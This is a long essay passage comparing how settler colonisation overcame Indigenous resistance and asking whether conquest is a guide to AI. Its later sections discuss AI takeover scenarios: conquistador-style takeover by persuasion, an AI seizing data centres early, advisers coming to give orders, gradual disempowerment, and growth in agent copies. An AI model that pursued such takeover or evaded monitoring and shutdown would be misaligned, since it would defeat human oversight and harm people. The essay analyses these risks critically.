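Some of the longest delays were in northern Australia. The British built Fort Dundas on Melville Island, north of Darwin, in 1824, and abandoned it within five years because of disease, isolation and attacks by the island's Tiwi people. In Arnhem Land, on the mainland to the east, two large cattle ventures collapsed between the 1880s and 1908. Aboriginal people had speared the cattle and fought the stockmen, but distance, climate and cattle disease also ruined stations in places with little fighting. The government made most of Arnhem Land an Aboriginal reserve in 1931.

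Further south, delays brought Aboriginal people no legal protection, because the Crown recognised no treaty with them. NITV's *Treaty in Victoria explained* (2026) attributes this partly to *terra nullius*, the legal idea that the land had belonged to nobody. In 1835 the settler John Batman claimed to have bought the land around present-day Melbourne from its Aboriginal owners, but the governor declared the deal void, saying the land already belonged to the Crown. The United States, by contrast, made more than 500 treaties with Indigenous nations between 1778 and 1871 and ratified about 374.

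American treaties did not stop the United States from taking the Black Hills, but they gave the Lakota legal grounds to sue a century later. Aboriginal people in New South Wales regained land when drought or raids drove a squatter off it, but they had no document to show the next squatter.

### What they were fighting for

Heke wanted to restore the chiefs' authority without driving out the settlers, whose trade he valued. By that standard, the peace of 1846 was close to a success. The Kīngitanga's main aims, keeping its land and governing itself, were also defensive. Tecumseh wanted to stop land sales and recover what Harrison had bought in 1809, which would still have left the Americans most of Ohio.

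Pontiac meant to drive the British out of the Great Lakes region and bring back the French, and he achieved neither. But many of his allies, according to Dowd, fought mainly over British disrespect, and they won real concessions on that point. In 1868 Titokowaru wanted the settlers off confiscated land in south Taranaki, and they left much of it for a few months.

The aims of Aboriginal fighters are harder to establish because settlers wrote most of the records. Some raids were probably for food or revenge, and others look like attempts to drive settlers out. The same group may have had different aims in different years.

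A limited aim was easier to achieve but not always easier to maintain. Heke's followers could cut down a flagstaff in a morning, but a land boundary had to be defended every year against settlers who could try again whenever they had the money or the numbers.

### What Indigenous peoples have recovered

Since the 1970s Indigenous peoples have recovered some land, money and authority, mostly through courts, negotiation and legislation. In New Zealand the government negotiates treaty settlements, which combine an apology with money and some land. Waikato-Tainui received a package worth $170 million in 1995, and Maniapoto received one worth $165 million in 2022. Meeting Place estimates that these settlements are typically worth 1 or 2 per cent of the value of the land taken, not counting improvements.

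The United States recognises more than 570 tribal governments, many with their own courts and police. In 2020 its Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, which includes much of Tulsa. Congress can still restrict what tribal governments do. In 1980 the court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

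Australia's High Court rejected *terra nullius* in 1992 and recognised native title, which protects rights under Indigenous law that have survived colonisation. Claimants must show a continuing connection to their country, and a claim fails wherever the land has already been granted as freehold. These rules favour peoples whom settlers reached late. The Yorta Yorta of the Murray River lost their case after a judge found that the "tide of history" had washed away their connection. In Arnhem Land, Aboriginal owners hold freehold title under a 1976 law, and most visitors need a permit to enter. Delaying settlement there may therefore have mattered more than anyone could have known at the time.

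Historians do not call any of this a restoration of independence, because the settlers' parliaments and courts still set its limits. In 2018 the Waitangi Tribunal recommended that new laws recognise the right of Te Rohe Pōtae Māori to govern themselves, as their leaders had requested in 1883.

Such gains can be insecure, as the Australian state of Victoria shows. Australia's first treaty between a government and Indigenous people took effect there in December 2025. It created an elected Aboriginal body, Gellung Warl, with no veto over laws or power over private land. Less than a year later the opposition won the state election in a landslide, and according to NITV's *‘Lots of emotions’* (2026) the new government planned to abolish the treaty and Gellung Warl.

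### A definition of failure

The fighters' own aims are a fairer standard for judging these struggles than survival. By that standard, resistance failed when people lost control over their land and law, whatever happened in battle. Ngāti Maniapoto lost that control in the years after 1886, when the Land Court began dividing their land, and not in 1864, when the British won the Waikato. Survival would be a more generous test, since many nineteenth-century settlers wrongly expected Māori and Aboriginal people to die out.

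## Testing the explanations against one another

Indigenous resistance clearly failed in three of the four conflicts, if failure means losing control over land and law. Pontiac's War is harder to call a failure, because the Great Lakes nations still held most of their country when it ended. A good explanation of the defeats should also account for why that war ended differently.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements of how badly each disadvantage hurt the Indigenous side. "Absent" means the people had no outside ally to lose.

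| Conflict | Numbers | Weapons | Supply | Division | Loss of an ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pontiac's War | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Tecumseh's confederacy | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| New Zealand Wars | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Absent |
| Australian frontier conflicts | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. Pontiac's allies had guns but no cannon, and several nations left the siege of Detroit early, though few Indigenous people fought for the British. In New Zealand both sides had firearms, and the modern pā reduced the British advantage in artillery. Aboriginal fighters coped with settlers' muskets for decades before horses and better rifles arrived. Their supply problem was mostly hunger, since livestock and armed settlers kept them from their food.

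If the marks are right, inferior weapons were not necessary for defeat, because Tecumseh's followers and Māori lost with guns of their own. Losing an ally wasn't necessary either, because Māori and Aboriginal peoples never had one. Both disadvantages may still have made defeat quicker or more complete.

Supply was a serious problem in all four conflicts, so it cannot explain why Pontiac's War ended differently. Numbers or division could explain it, because both factors were weak in that war and strong in the others, but we cannot separate their effects using the table.

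New Zealand's wars help separate the effects of division and numbers. In the northern war of 1845–46, Māori were severely divided, with Ngāpuhi fighting on both sides, but they still outnumbered settlers in the North Island, and Heke and Kawiti kept their land. In the 1860s Māori were again divided, but settlers were far more numerous, and the government confiscated most of the Waikato. This comparison suggests that numbers mattered more than division, although Britain also had fewer troops in New Zealand in the 1840s and Heke was not trying to remove the settlers.

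If each of five disadvantages is either strong or not, there are 32 possible combinations. These conflicts cover only four of them, but other wars can provide examples of some of the rest.

### Settlers who stayed a minority

In Africa, European settlers took a lot of land but never became a majority. The population and land figures below come from Paine (2018), *Colonial Institutions and Democracy*. The Algerian figures exclude the Sahara, and the dates of the fighting are approximate.

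| Territory | Settlers' share of population | Share of land taken for settlers | Armed struggle | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1% | 7% | 1952–60 | 1963 |
| Southern Rhodesia (Zimbabwe) | 6% | 50% | Mid-1960s to 1979 | 1980 |
| Algeria | 11% | 34% | 1954–62 | 1962 |
| South Africa | 20% | 87% | 1961–90 | 1994 |

Settlers therefore did not need a majority to take land, but no settler minority in the table kept political control permanently. Recovering the land often took longer than regaining political control. White farmers still owned much of Zimbabwe's best farmland twenty years after majority rule.

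Even a small settler population made majority rule much harder to win. Paine found that all six African colonies where Europeans ever exceeded 5 per cent of the population went through a major liberation war, while most of the others gained independence peacefully. Between 1955 and 1970, about 26 per cent of people in the settler colonies had the legal right to vote, compared with 70 per cent elsewhere. Paine's explanation is that settlers had more to lose from an African government than officials or traders did, because they owned farms that Africans could easily have taken over and run.

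In two of these wars, the colonial side did well militarily but lost politically. British forces had the upper hand in Kenya, but according to CCCOnline's *5.17 Africa*, a college textbook chapter, Britain was financially over-extended and granted independence anyway. In Rhodesia, the Study of Internal Conflict's *Rhodesian Bush War 1965–80* (2023) credits the white government with military success. The government was forced into peace talks in London in 1979 after South Africa, under international pressure, cut off its fuel.

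*Rhodesia's War of Numbers* (Brownell 2008) blames population instead, arguing that the small white population was already under strain before the guerrilla war escalated. Many whites were recent immigrants who left when life became difficult, while the African population was growing fast. In New Zealand in the 1860s, by contrast, settlers arrived in large numbers during the war and the Māori population was falling.

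Brownell also thinks that if whites had been a majority, Britain would obviously have granted Rhodesia the dominion status under which Canada and Australia had become independent in practice. Nobody can check what Britain would have done. In a review of Brownell's later book, *The Collapse of Rhodesia*, Nyamunda (2013) accepts that the population imbalance was critical but thinks Brownell overstates its importance. Nyamunda also points out that Brownell relied mainly on official sources and didn't consult Zimbabweans about their own history.

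Population share also cannot be the whole explanation, because Algeria had proportionally almost twice as many settlers as Rhodesia but won independence 18 years before Zimbabwe did. Algeria's settlers depended on the French army and were French citizens who could move to France. Macmillan's *French-Speaking Regions* estimates that 900,000 of Algeria's 1.25 million Europeans and Indigenous Jews fled after the war. Rhodesia's settlers had governed themselves since 1923 and had their own army, so Britain could not end the war simply by withdrawing troops.

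South Africa's whites had no European state ready to take them all in, as Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025) points out. But they relied on Black workers, so opponents of apartheid could put pressure on them by striking. Settlers who do most of their own work are less vulnerable to such strikes, which may be one reason a settler majority is so hard to dislodge.

Africans also had advantages that the peoples in the four conflicts lacked. Neighbouring states sheltered guerrillas, the Soviet Union and China armed some of them, and by the 1960s colonial rule had lost much of its legitimacy. These cases are still good evidence that numbers matter to permanent control, but they don't separate the effect of numbers from the effects of other factors.

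### Why settlers come and why they stop

In *Settling for Less* (2023), the political scientist Lachlan McNamee asks what determines whether settlers arrive at all, and he separates the interests of states from those of settlers. A state usually wants to control territory cheaply, and settlers who provoke a war make that expensive. Britain drew a boundary in 1763 to hold settlers back, and the United States banned settlement on Indigenous land in 1783 for the same purpose, but squatters ignored both.

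According to McNamee, states send settlers mainly when a rival threatens a border region or its people rebel, hoping that settlers who share the rulers' ethnicity will be loyal. In other cases settlers go on their own, for gold or cheap farmland, and the state follows because it fears they will start a costly war or found a separate country. McNamee calls this second pattern "strategic fatalism", and it describes the Ohio Valley well.

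McNamee thinks economic growth eventually ends large-scale frontier settlement. As cities offer better jobs, fewer people want a farm on a distant frontier, and the state has to pay them more to go. He finds that such settlement becomes rare once national income passes about $6,000 per person.

His best evidence comes from New Guinea, an island that two states tried to settle. Indonesia moved about 300,000 people into the western half between 1984 and 1999, spending about $5,000 per family. Australia governed the eastern half and offered tax breaks and subsidies, but few Australians came. A 1953 study for the Australian government estimated that each settler would cost about £50,000, roughly a million US dollars today. Australia gave up and backed Papua New Guinea's independence.

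McNamee applies the same reasoning to northern Australia, where the government spent heavily in the early twentieth century to attract white settlers but failed. He believes Aboriginal people in the north would have suffered the same fate as those in the south if large numbers of white farmers had arrived before Australians moved to the cities. If he is right, an early delay there gained much more than the few years it seemed to.

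In a review of *Settling for Less*, Cooper (2024) doubts that McNamee has found a cause rather than a correlation. European countries had been building cities and factories since the eighteenth century, through both the growth and the collapse of their empires. They also gave up colonies with many settlers and colonies with very few at about the same time, mostly between 1945 and 1965. Cooper suspects that the Second World War and rivalry between empires had more to do with the timing, and he criticises McNamee for leaving out Algeria and Kenya.

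Israel is another difficult case for McNamee, because it is rich but its citizens still settle in the West Bank. McNamee replies that most of those settlements are within commuting distance of Israeli cities. Gaza was further away, and it never had more than 10,000 settlers before Israel withdrew them in 2005. Spectre thinks the Palestinian uprising also made the Gaza settlements too expensive to defend, and criticizes McNamee for paying too little attention to what Indigenous people do to make settlement more expensive.

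That criticism matters here because McNamee's theory is about how many settlers want to come, which resistance can change. His account of rising costs is still useful, even if Cooper is right that it cannot explain the end of the empires. Ohio in 1800 had cheap, fertile land close to a growing population of farmers, so neither government had much chance of keeping them out.

### Isandlwana and Adwa

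On 22 January 1879 a Zulu army of more than 20,000 attacked a British camp at Isandlwana, in what is now South Africa. The roughly 1,800 defenders had breech-loading rifles and two field guns, while most of the Zulu fought with spears or old muskets. The Zulu killed more than 1,300 of the defenders. At least 1,000 Zulu also died, and the rest of the army went home to recover.

Britain sent reinforcements and invaded again with about 25,000 men, including 7,000 Africans. On 4 July about 5,000 of them formed a hollow square near the Zulu capital, Ulundi, and defeated the Zulu army with rifles, artillery and two Gatling guns. Fewer than 20 of the British force died. The British exiled King Cetshwayo, divided his kingdom among 13 chiefs, and annexed it eight years later.

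Britain, like the United States after St Clair's defeat, could lose an army and pay for another, while the Zulu could not replace their dead in the same way. Britain did not need a large settler population to win. Natal, the colony next to the Zulu kingdom, had fewer than 30,000 white inhabitants. British regiments supplied most of the soldiers in both Zululand and the Waikato, so having more soldiers should be treated as a separate advantage from having more settlers.

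Ethiopia won its war against Italy. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, Emperor Menelik II led perhaps 100,000 men against an Italian army of fewer than 18,000, many of them Eritrean. Most of Menelik's men had rifles, which he had bought from several European countries, including Italy. They killed about 6,000 of the invaders and captured nearly 4,000. In a treaty that October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

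Menelik won at Adwa when most of the usual disadvantages were missing, so the battle doesn't show which of them mattered most. He had brought together regional rulers who had often fought one another, but he also had far more men than Italy, modern weapons and a choice of foreign suppliers. Few Italian farmers had settled in neighbouring Eritrea, so he didn't face a growing settler population either.

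Menelik's one remaining disadvantage was supply. His army had eaten most of the food in the district and would soon have had to disperse. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, might have saved his own army by waiting another week or two, but he attacked, partly because his government was pressing him for a victory.

Italy kept Eritrea and attacked Ethiopia again in 1935, this time with aircraft, poison gas and hundreds of thousands of troops. It occupied the country until 1941, when Ethiopian and British forces drove it out. Adwa had given Ethiopia almost forty years of independence, and no Italian settler society had grown up there in that time.

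### How the causes fed one another

The explanations are hard to separate partly because each disadvantage tended to make the others worse. More settlers meant more taxes and credit, which paid for roads, forts and soldiers. The roads made it easier for other settlers to come. In Pennsylvania, farmers followed the army's road to Fort Pitt. The political scientist James Scott, whose argument Spectre summarises, thinks railways, all-weather roads and telegraphs similarly let lowland states in Southeast Asia control highland people whom distance had protected.

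Settler growth also encouraged division among Indigenous peoples. Black Hoof and Little Turtle had fought the United States before they decided that peace offered their people a better chance. Each leader who made peace left fewer people to continue the war, which gave the next leader a stronger reason to do the same, so an alliance could fall apart without anyone being disloyal or foolish.

Losing land also made it harder to supply fighters, because families without fields or game could not feed them. The presence of settlers made outside allies less useful too. For example, to create the barrier state it proposed in 1814, Britain would have had to remove the Americans already living there or protect Indigenous nations from them.

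Sometimes an advantage in soldiers and supply came first and led to an advantage in settler numbers. In the Waikato, British troops arrived first, and the government then confiscated the land and brought in military settlers to occupy it.

The process could also run in reverse. In Rhodesia, the war kept white men away from their jobs for longer and longer periods of military service, and more families left. This left fewer soldiers and taxpayers, so those who stayed had to serve more. Brownell argues that the guerrilla war worsened an existing population problem. If he is right, an armed movement could defeat a settler state without beating its army, as long as the settlers had somewhere else to go.

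This makes the grid less informative than it looks. Numbers and division may both be marked strong in the same three conflicts because growing numbers helped cause division. Adding up the strong marks would then count some of the effect of numbers twice.

### Would numbers have been enough?

The ideal test would be a people who were united, well armed, reliably supplied and backed by a loyal ally, but who still lost their country to a settler majority. None of these wars provides such a case. In South Africa and Zululand, a colonial power conquered without a settler majority, so the strongest argument that settler numbers mattered is about keeping control after conquest.

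Comparing districts might help more than comparing countries. Historians could, for example, compare North Island tribes with similar weapons and internal divisions to see whether those that received more settlers lost land sooner. They would have to allow for the quality of the land, since Ngāti Porou kept most of their land but few settlers wanted it.

### Was supply independent of numbers?

Taylor argues that good supply won the New Zealand Wars. He says Britain could lose battles and still win a campaign because it could out-produce Māori and sustain its forces for longer, and he traces this to the economic and industrial resources behind the army. If supply is understood this way, it depends heavily on a society's size and wealth, which makes it less distinct from them as an explanation.

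Better organisation clearly mattered in particular campaigns. To show that it could decide a whole war, historians would need cases in which a much larger and richer society lost because it never solved its supply problems, or a small one held out because it did. A full study of Māori food and transport would show whether the Kīngitanga was close to solving its supply problems in 1863.

Rhodesia is another test case. If its leaders agreed to negotiate soon after losing fuel, and before emigration had seriously weakened the army, that would support the supply explanation. If they were already running out of men when they agreed, that would support Brownell's explanation. Cabinet papers and monthly migration figures could help to establish when the leaders changed their position and how many people had left by then. The two pressures may be impossible to separate completely, because a fuel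 shortage was itself a reason to leave.

### Could unity have outlasted growth?

Uniting gives an alliance a single increase in strength, whereas a growing settler population keeps increasing. Suppose unity multiplies the Indigenous side's strength by k, and the settler population doubles every T years. Settler growth will cancel the gain after D years, when

2^(D/T) = k, so D = T · log₂ k

Ohio's population doubled every 4.3 years in the 1800s. At that rate, an alliance that doubled its strength would gain 4.3 years, and one that quadrupled it would gain 8.6. New Zealand's doubling time after 1858 was about seven years, so the gains there would be about 7 and 14 years. The United States as a whole doubled only about every 23 years, so an alliance measured against the whole country would gain more time, but it would also start much further behind.

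This calculation treats every settler as adding the same military strength, which is wrong. Unity could also have done more than delay the settlers if it had made war too expensive for the government or frightened migrants away. Raids frightened settlers off the Pennsylvania frontier in the 1750s, but migration to New Zealand rose during the fighting there.

Under McNamee's theory, a Great Lakes confederacy might have had to hold its boundary for a century before the demand for farmland faded, because most Americans lived in the countryside until about 1920. Records of how quickly settlers returned after raids, and of whether longer wars kept them away for longer, would show whether that was possible. Settlers returned to the Pennsylvania frontier within a few years, which suggests that a confederacy could not have held out that long, at least without an ally.

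### A small and selective sample

The four main conflicts all took place in countries where settlers became a majority. Algeria, Kenya and Zimbabwe are useful comparisons because settlers remained a minority there. Choosing cases this way may make the contrast look sharper than it is. The victories at Isandlwana and Adwa are also unusual, which is why people remember them.

Paine's sample of 43 African countries is better because it includes places with hardly any settlers, but settlers made up more than 5 per cent of the population in only six of them. He counts only four colonies anywhere in which European settlers became a majority. A fairer study would include less familiar frontiers, such as Siberia and the Argentine Pampas, and would assess each people's numbers, weapons, supplies, unity and allies before considering whether they kept their land.

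A comparison of settler numbers would still face the problem that settlers did not choose their destinations at random. Saylor Academy's *Settler Colonies* explains that Europeans in southern and eastern Africa could settle only in malaria-free uplands, and that Africans were immune to the diseases Europeans brought. The same conditions therefore kept settlers few and Africans numerous. *Endogenous Processes of Colonial Settlement* (Frankema, Green and Hillbom, 2016) argues more generally that settlement developed through local interactions and should not be treated as an independent cause. Effective resistance might itself have kept settler numbers low, and a historian who looked only at population figures would then mistakenly attribute the resistance's success to those low numbers.

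## Whether colonial conquest is a guide to AI at all

Writers who compare AI with colonial conquest usually choose the Spanish conquistadors, who took over existing empires, and seldom the settlers who fought Tecumseh or the Kīngitanga. The best-known comparison is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). Some people thought an AI system would need godlike powers to take over the world, because it would start with almost nothing and have to become stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replied that small groups of Europeans had conquered large regions without being anywhere near that strong.

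### Three conquerors

| Leader | European soldiers | What he took | Epidemic at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | The Aztec empire | Smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire | A severe plague, during a civil war |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | None that helped him |

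Kokotajlo accepts that better weapons, armour and ships helped these men, but he doubts that technology was enough. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of such encounters. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century.

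All three relied on local allies. Cortés made his final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous warriors. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start with a small force, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

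Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might take over with a modest advantage, few resources and little knowledge of the world at the start. He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders. He adds that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI.

A commenter on the talk, citing the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, said that Indigenous peoples were looking for allies against one another. If so, the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, were using him as much as he was using them, and he needed less cunning than Kokotajlo supposes. The comparison is no less worrying, though, because people who want to beat a rival may turn to a dangerous ally without any persuasion.

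### The challenge about disease

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. The disagreement was partly about how much an epidemic weakens a state. If a state that loses 90 per cent of its people keeps a tenth of its strength, the Aztecs would still have vastly outnumbered Cortés's Spaniards. But if such a loss destroys the chain of command, the state may no longer function well enough to fight.

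Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct.

He was probably too quick to drop it. Smallpox reached Mexico before the final siege of Tenochtitlan, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Afonso had neither advantage, but he attempted much less, since he wanted to hold ports and did not plan to rule the empires behind them. None of the three cases shows a small force conquering a large, healthy and stable state.

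### Attacking too early

Another, more hopeful argument from Cortés's conquest is that competition could lead an AI system to attack too early. The Aztecs nearly destroyed his army in 1520, and with slightly different luck they might have finished it. He didn't wait for a stronger force, because some other European might have conquered Mexico first. AI systems that expect competition from other AI systems might make the same calculation. The first to seize poorly defended data centres could gain a lead over the rest, but it would start a war with people, perhaps before it was strong enough to win. People might beat it, especially if it still needed human helpers and they refused.

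Even according to this argument, killing Cortés would not have let the Aztecs hold off Europe for long. The Ohio confederacy likewise gained only a few years by destroying St Clair's army. People who defeated an early AI attack would have a great advantage over both, because they could stop building such systems or change how they built them, whereas the Aztecs had no say in how many ships left Spain.

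### Losing without a decisive battle

Cortés had to win at Tenochtitlan, but settlers could lose battles, as they did against Titokowaru, and still prevail because their numbers kept growing elsewhere. If AI systems resemble settlers, people could shut down every system that openly disobeyed them and still lose control, because companies and governments would go on handing work and decisions to the remaining systems.

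Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system tried to seize power. Companies would replace workers and then managers with cheaper or more capable machines. AI systems would also produce more of the culture and run more of the state. Companies, culture and the state now need people, which gives people some influence over them. As that need disappeared, all three could drift away from human interests, and people might have no way to bring them back.

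David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them to work and fight. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. The difference between empires and settler societies gives this some support, since Spanish governors needed Indigenous labour and settlers in Ohio mostly did not. But being needed protected Indigenous people poorly in Spanish America, where many died doing forced labour.

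The closest historical parallel to gradual disempowerment is probably the King Country after 1886, where individual owners sold land that no army had taken. An owner might have had good reasons to sell, just as a company might have good reasons to replace its staff when its competitors have done so. But the government planned the King Country purchases, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without anyone planning it.

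Barnett, who had challenged Kokotajlo about disease, replied to Kulveit's announcement of the paper with a more hopeful comparison, to aristocrats during the industrial revolution. They lost power as a class, but because the economy grew, they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks people could likewise lose relative power to AI without becoming worse off.

Aristocrats, however, kept much of their property and had plenty of influence over the laws that protected it. Most of the peoples in the settler wars lost both. Barnett's comparison therefore depends on humans keeping rights they can enforce after AI systems become more powerful than humans.

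### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to gradual scenarios for a different reason, which is that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down, such as protest movements and new laws. He expects major social conflict, some of it provoked by the mere belief that very powerful AI is coming, and thinks this conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process.

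Jedlička is probably right that a gradual loss of control to AI would not be peaceful. Indigenous peoples did resist in the settler wars, and some of them won decades of self-government. But resistance also had effects that its leaders didn't want, such as the arrival of military settlers in the Waikato, so conflict alone would not guarantee a better result.

### Other objections

The biggest difference between the two cases is that people design, train and own AI systems, whereas Indigenous peoples had no part in making the settlers. Developers can test a system before releasing it and switch it off afterwards. Some critics go further and say that AI has no goals and does nothing without a human prompt. That argument was more convincing before AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction, including some their users never expected.

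Defenders of the analogy can reply that Cortés had a superior too. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. On this view, people are in the governor's position as well as the Aztecs'. But the governor learned of events in Mexico weeks late, while a company can monitor its AI systems continuously. People therefore have a real chance to prevent a takeover if the monitoring works and someone acts on what it finds.

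People also begin with all the land, weapons and factories. Kokotajlo would answer that the Aztecs had nearly everything in Mexico, and that Cortés got most of his army from their subjects and neighbours. This reply works better for conquistadors than for settlers, because settlers could draw on shipyards, banks and regiments in Britain that Māori had no way to attack. AI systems have no such home country, since the computers and power stations they depend on are in places people govern.

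A third objection is that AI systems are not a single group. They come from rival companies, do different jobs and may share no goal they would fight for. Kokotajlo replies that the conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still won. Settlers also quarrelled constantly, but nearly all of them wanted land, and Kokotajlo himself presumes that the conquistadors "were united in the ways that mattered". Nobody knows whether AI systems would be united in that way, and some of them might help people against the rest.

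The final objection is that these cases became famous because the invaders won. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked. He knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he predicted that there would be similar conquerors at around the same time, and he then found Afonso. That is better than picking three favourites, but a search for successful conquerors still leaves out the ones who failed. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said he didn't know about the rest of the world.

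Other attempts at conquest also failed. Afonso failed to take Aden, in present-day Yemen, in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor had sent after Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Counting every attempt, including the failures, would give a better idea of the odds than any number of victories. The four settler conflicts are also a selective sample.

Even people who accept the comparison may get little practical advice from it. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* compares the Aztecs, Māori and Aboriginal Australians with AI partly in mind. It suggests that a weaker side does better if it adopts the newcomers' technology quickly, coordinates well, learns how its opponents think and can inflict serious losses on invaders. But it also says that, even after five centuries, it is unclear what the Aztec emperor Moctezuma should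 have done about Cortés. The advice can also conflict, because a show of force may either persuade an opponent to negotiate or provoke reprisals.

### The companies as colonisers

In *The AI Raj* (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger casts technology companies as the colonisers, using the East India Company as her model. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia, and by 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa with the help of a private army.

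Stanger thinks technology firms are repeating this process much faster. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she compares the Company's rise with the rapid spread through public life of DOGE, the cost-cutting office the Trump administration created in 2025. She expects private firms to gain control over information, essential infrastructure and money, and warns of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". She extended the argument in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (2026), where she argues that a few private firms are writing the rules of American public life without citizens' input.

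*The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that the journalist Karen Hao sees OpenAI's ambitions as rivalling those of a colonial power. The historian William Dalrymple has also compared big technology firms with the East India Company. Unlike AI companies, the East India Company had an army, which at its peak had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as England's own, according to Common Dreams.

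Stanger's comparison is to an empire rather than a settler society, because the East India Company ruled a large Indian majority and needed its taxes and soldiers. It also suggests different remedies. A government can regulate a company, break it up or take over its functions, but none of those would stop a machine that had escaped everyone's control. Even with a company, a government takeover doesn't necessarily free the people it ruled. Britain ended the Company's rule in 1858 and then governed India itself for another 89 years.

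Both readings can be right. A company might use AI to gain power over everyone else and then lose control of the AI, much as in Kokotajlo's story about the advisers.

### Indigenous critics

Indigenous writers on AI have mostly criticised companies and governments, and have paid less attention to whether AI itself resembles a colonial conqueror. An article published by the rights organisation Cultural Survival reports that Indigenous participants often leave meetings about AI feeling patronised by industry leaders. It also calls experts' fears about existential threats well founded. In another Cultural Survival article, Paik-Mander describes the AI industry as the latest rush to extract resources from Indigenous lands, and calls for companies to obtain the consent of the people who live there.

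*Decolonising Technological Futures* (2019), by Ruth Irwin and Te Haumoana White, is the closest thing to a direct reply to writing about AI takeover. It responds to *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book about advanced AI. Irwin is a Pākehā philosopher, and the article introduces White as paramount chief of Poutama, on the west coast of New Zealand's North Island. They accuse Tegmark and similar writers of favouring a kind of benign dictatorship and of understanding little about politics. Tegmark fears machines that could reproduce without people. Irwin and White think such machines might make exploitation worse, but might also leave people as one species among many, with more room for the natural world.

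They also write that for Indigenous people in settler nations, colonialism is "far from finished". People who use the takeover analogy tend to ignore this when they treat conquest as a completed event that all of humanity can now learn from. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) want researchers to take colonial history seriously but warn against grand historical narratives and against "speaking for the oppressed".

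White's own experience is not simply a victory or a defeat. He is restoring forest on his family's land with money from a road-building company, and he deals with the government only when he needs to. He told Irwin, "If you are relying on the government to keep you alive, you will die."

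## Numbers and supply: AI systems compared with settlers

Ohio's settler population took 4.3 years to double in the 1800s. In the year to mid-2026, the number of AI agents that the world's chips could run was doubling in under six months. If settlers won the land mainly because of their numbers, an opponent that multiplies this fast would be harder to resist than any the Shawnee or Māori faced. But AI systems depend on people to make their chips and generate their electricity, a weakness that settlers did not have.

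### Counting copies

A settler population grew when a family arrived or a child was born. An AI company adds a copy of a model by loading the same file onto more chips, and the copy starts with everything the original learned in training. If C is the compute available for running models, and c is the compute that one copy uses, the number of copies that can run at once is roughly

N = C / c

C grows as companies buy chips, and c shrinks as chips and software get better at running the model. The two changes multiply:

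N₂/N₁ = (C₂/C₁) × (c₁/c₂)

With twice the hardware and half the compute per copy, a company can run four times as many copies.

The newest figures, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, show that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated these figures from chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs agents. Agents need a lot of fast memory as well as raw computing power, and the newest chips have improved most at that kind of work.

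In the formula, C₂/C₁ is 2.6 and N₂/N₁ is 4.6, so c₁/c₂ is 4.6 / 2.6, or about 1.8. This means each copy used a little over half as much raw computing power at the end of the year as at the start. The number of copies doubled about every 5.5 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 4.6).

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers in Ohio | 1800–1810 | 4.3 years |
| Computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months |
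| Total AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 5.5 months |

If that pace continued for 4.3 years, the time Ohio took to double, the number of agents would grow about 700 times, but it probably won't. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's estimate, says Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total capacity of all chips grew 4.6 times. Nvidia's GB300 chip could run eight times as many agents as the older H200, but the next chip, the VR200, should run only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

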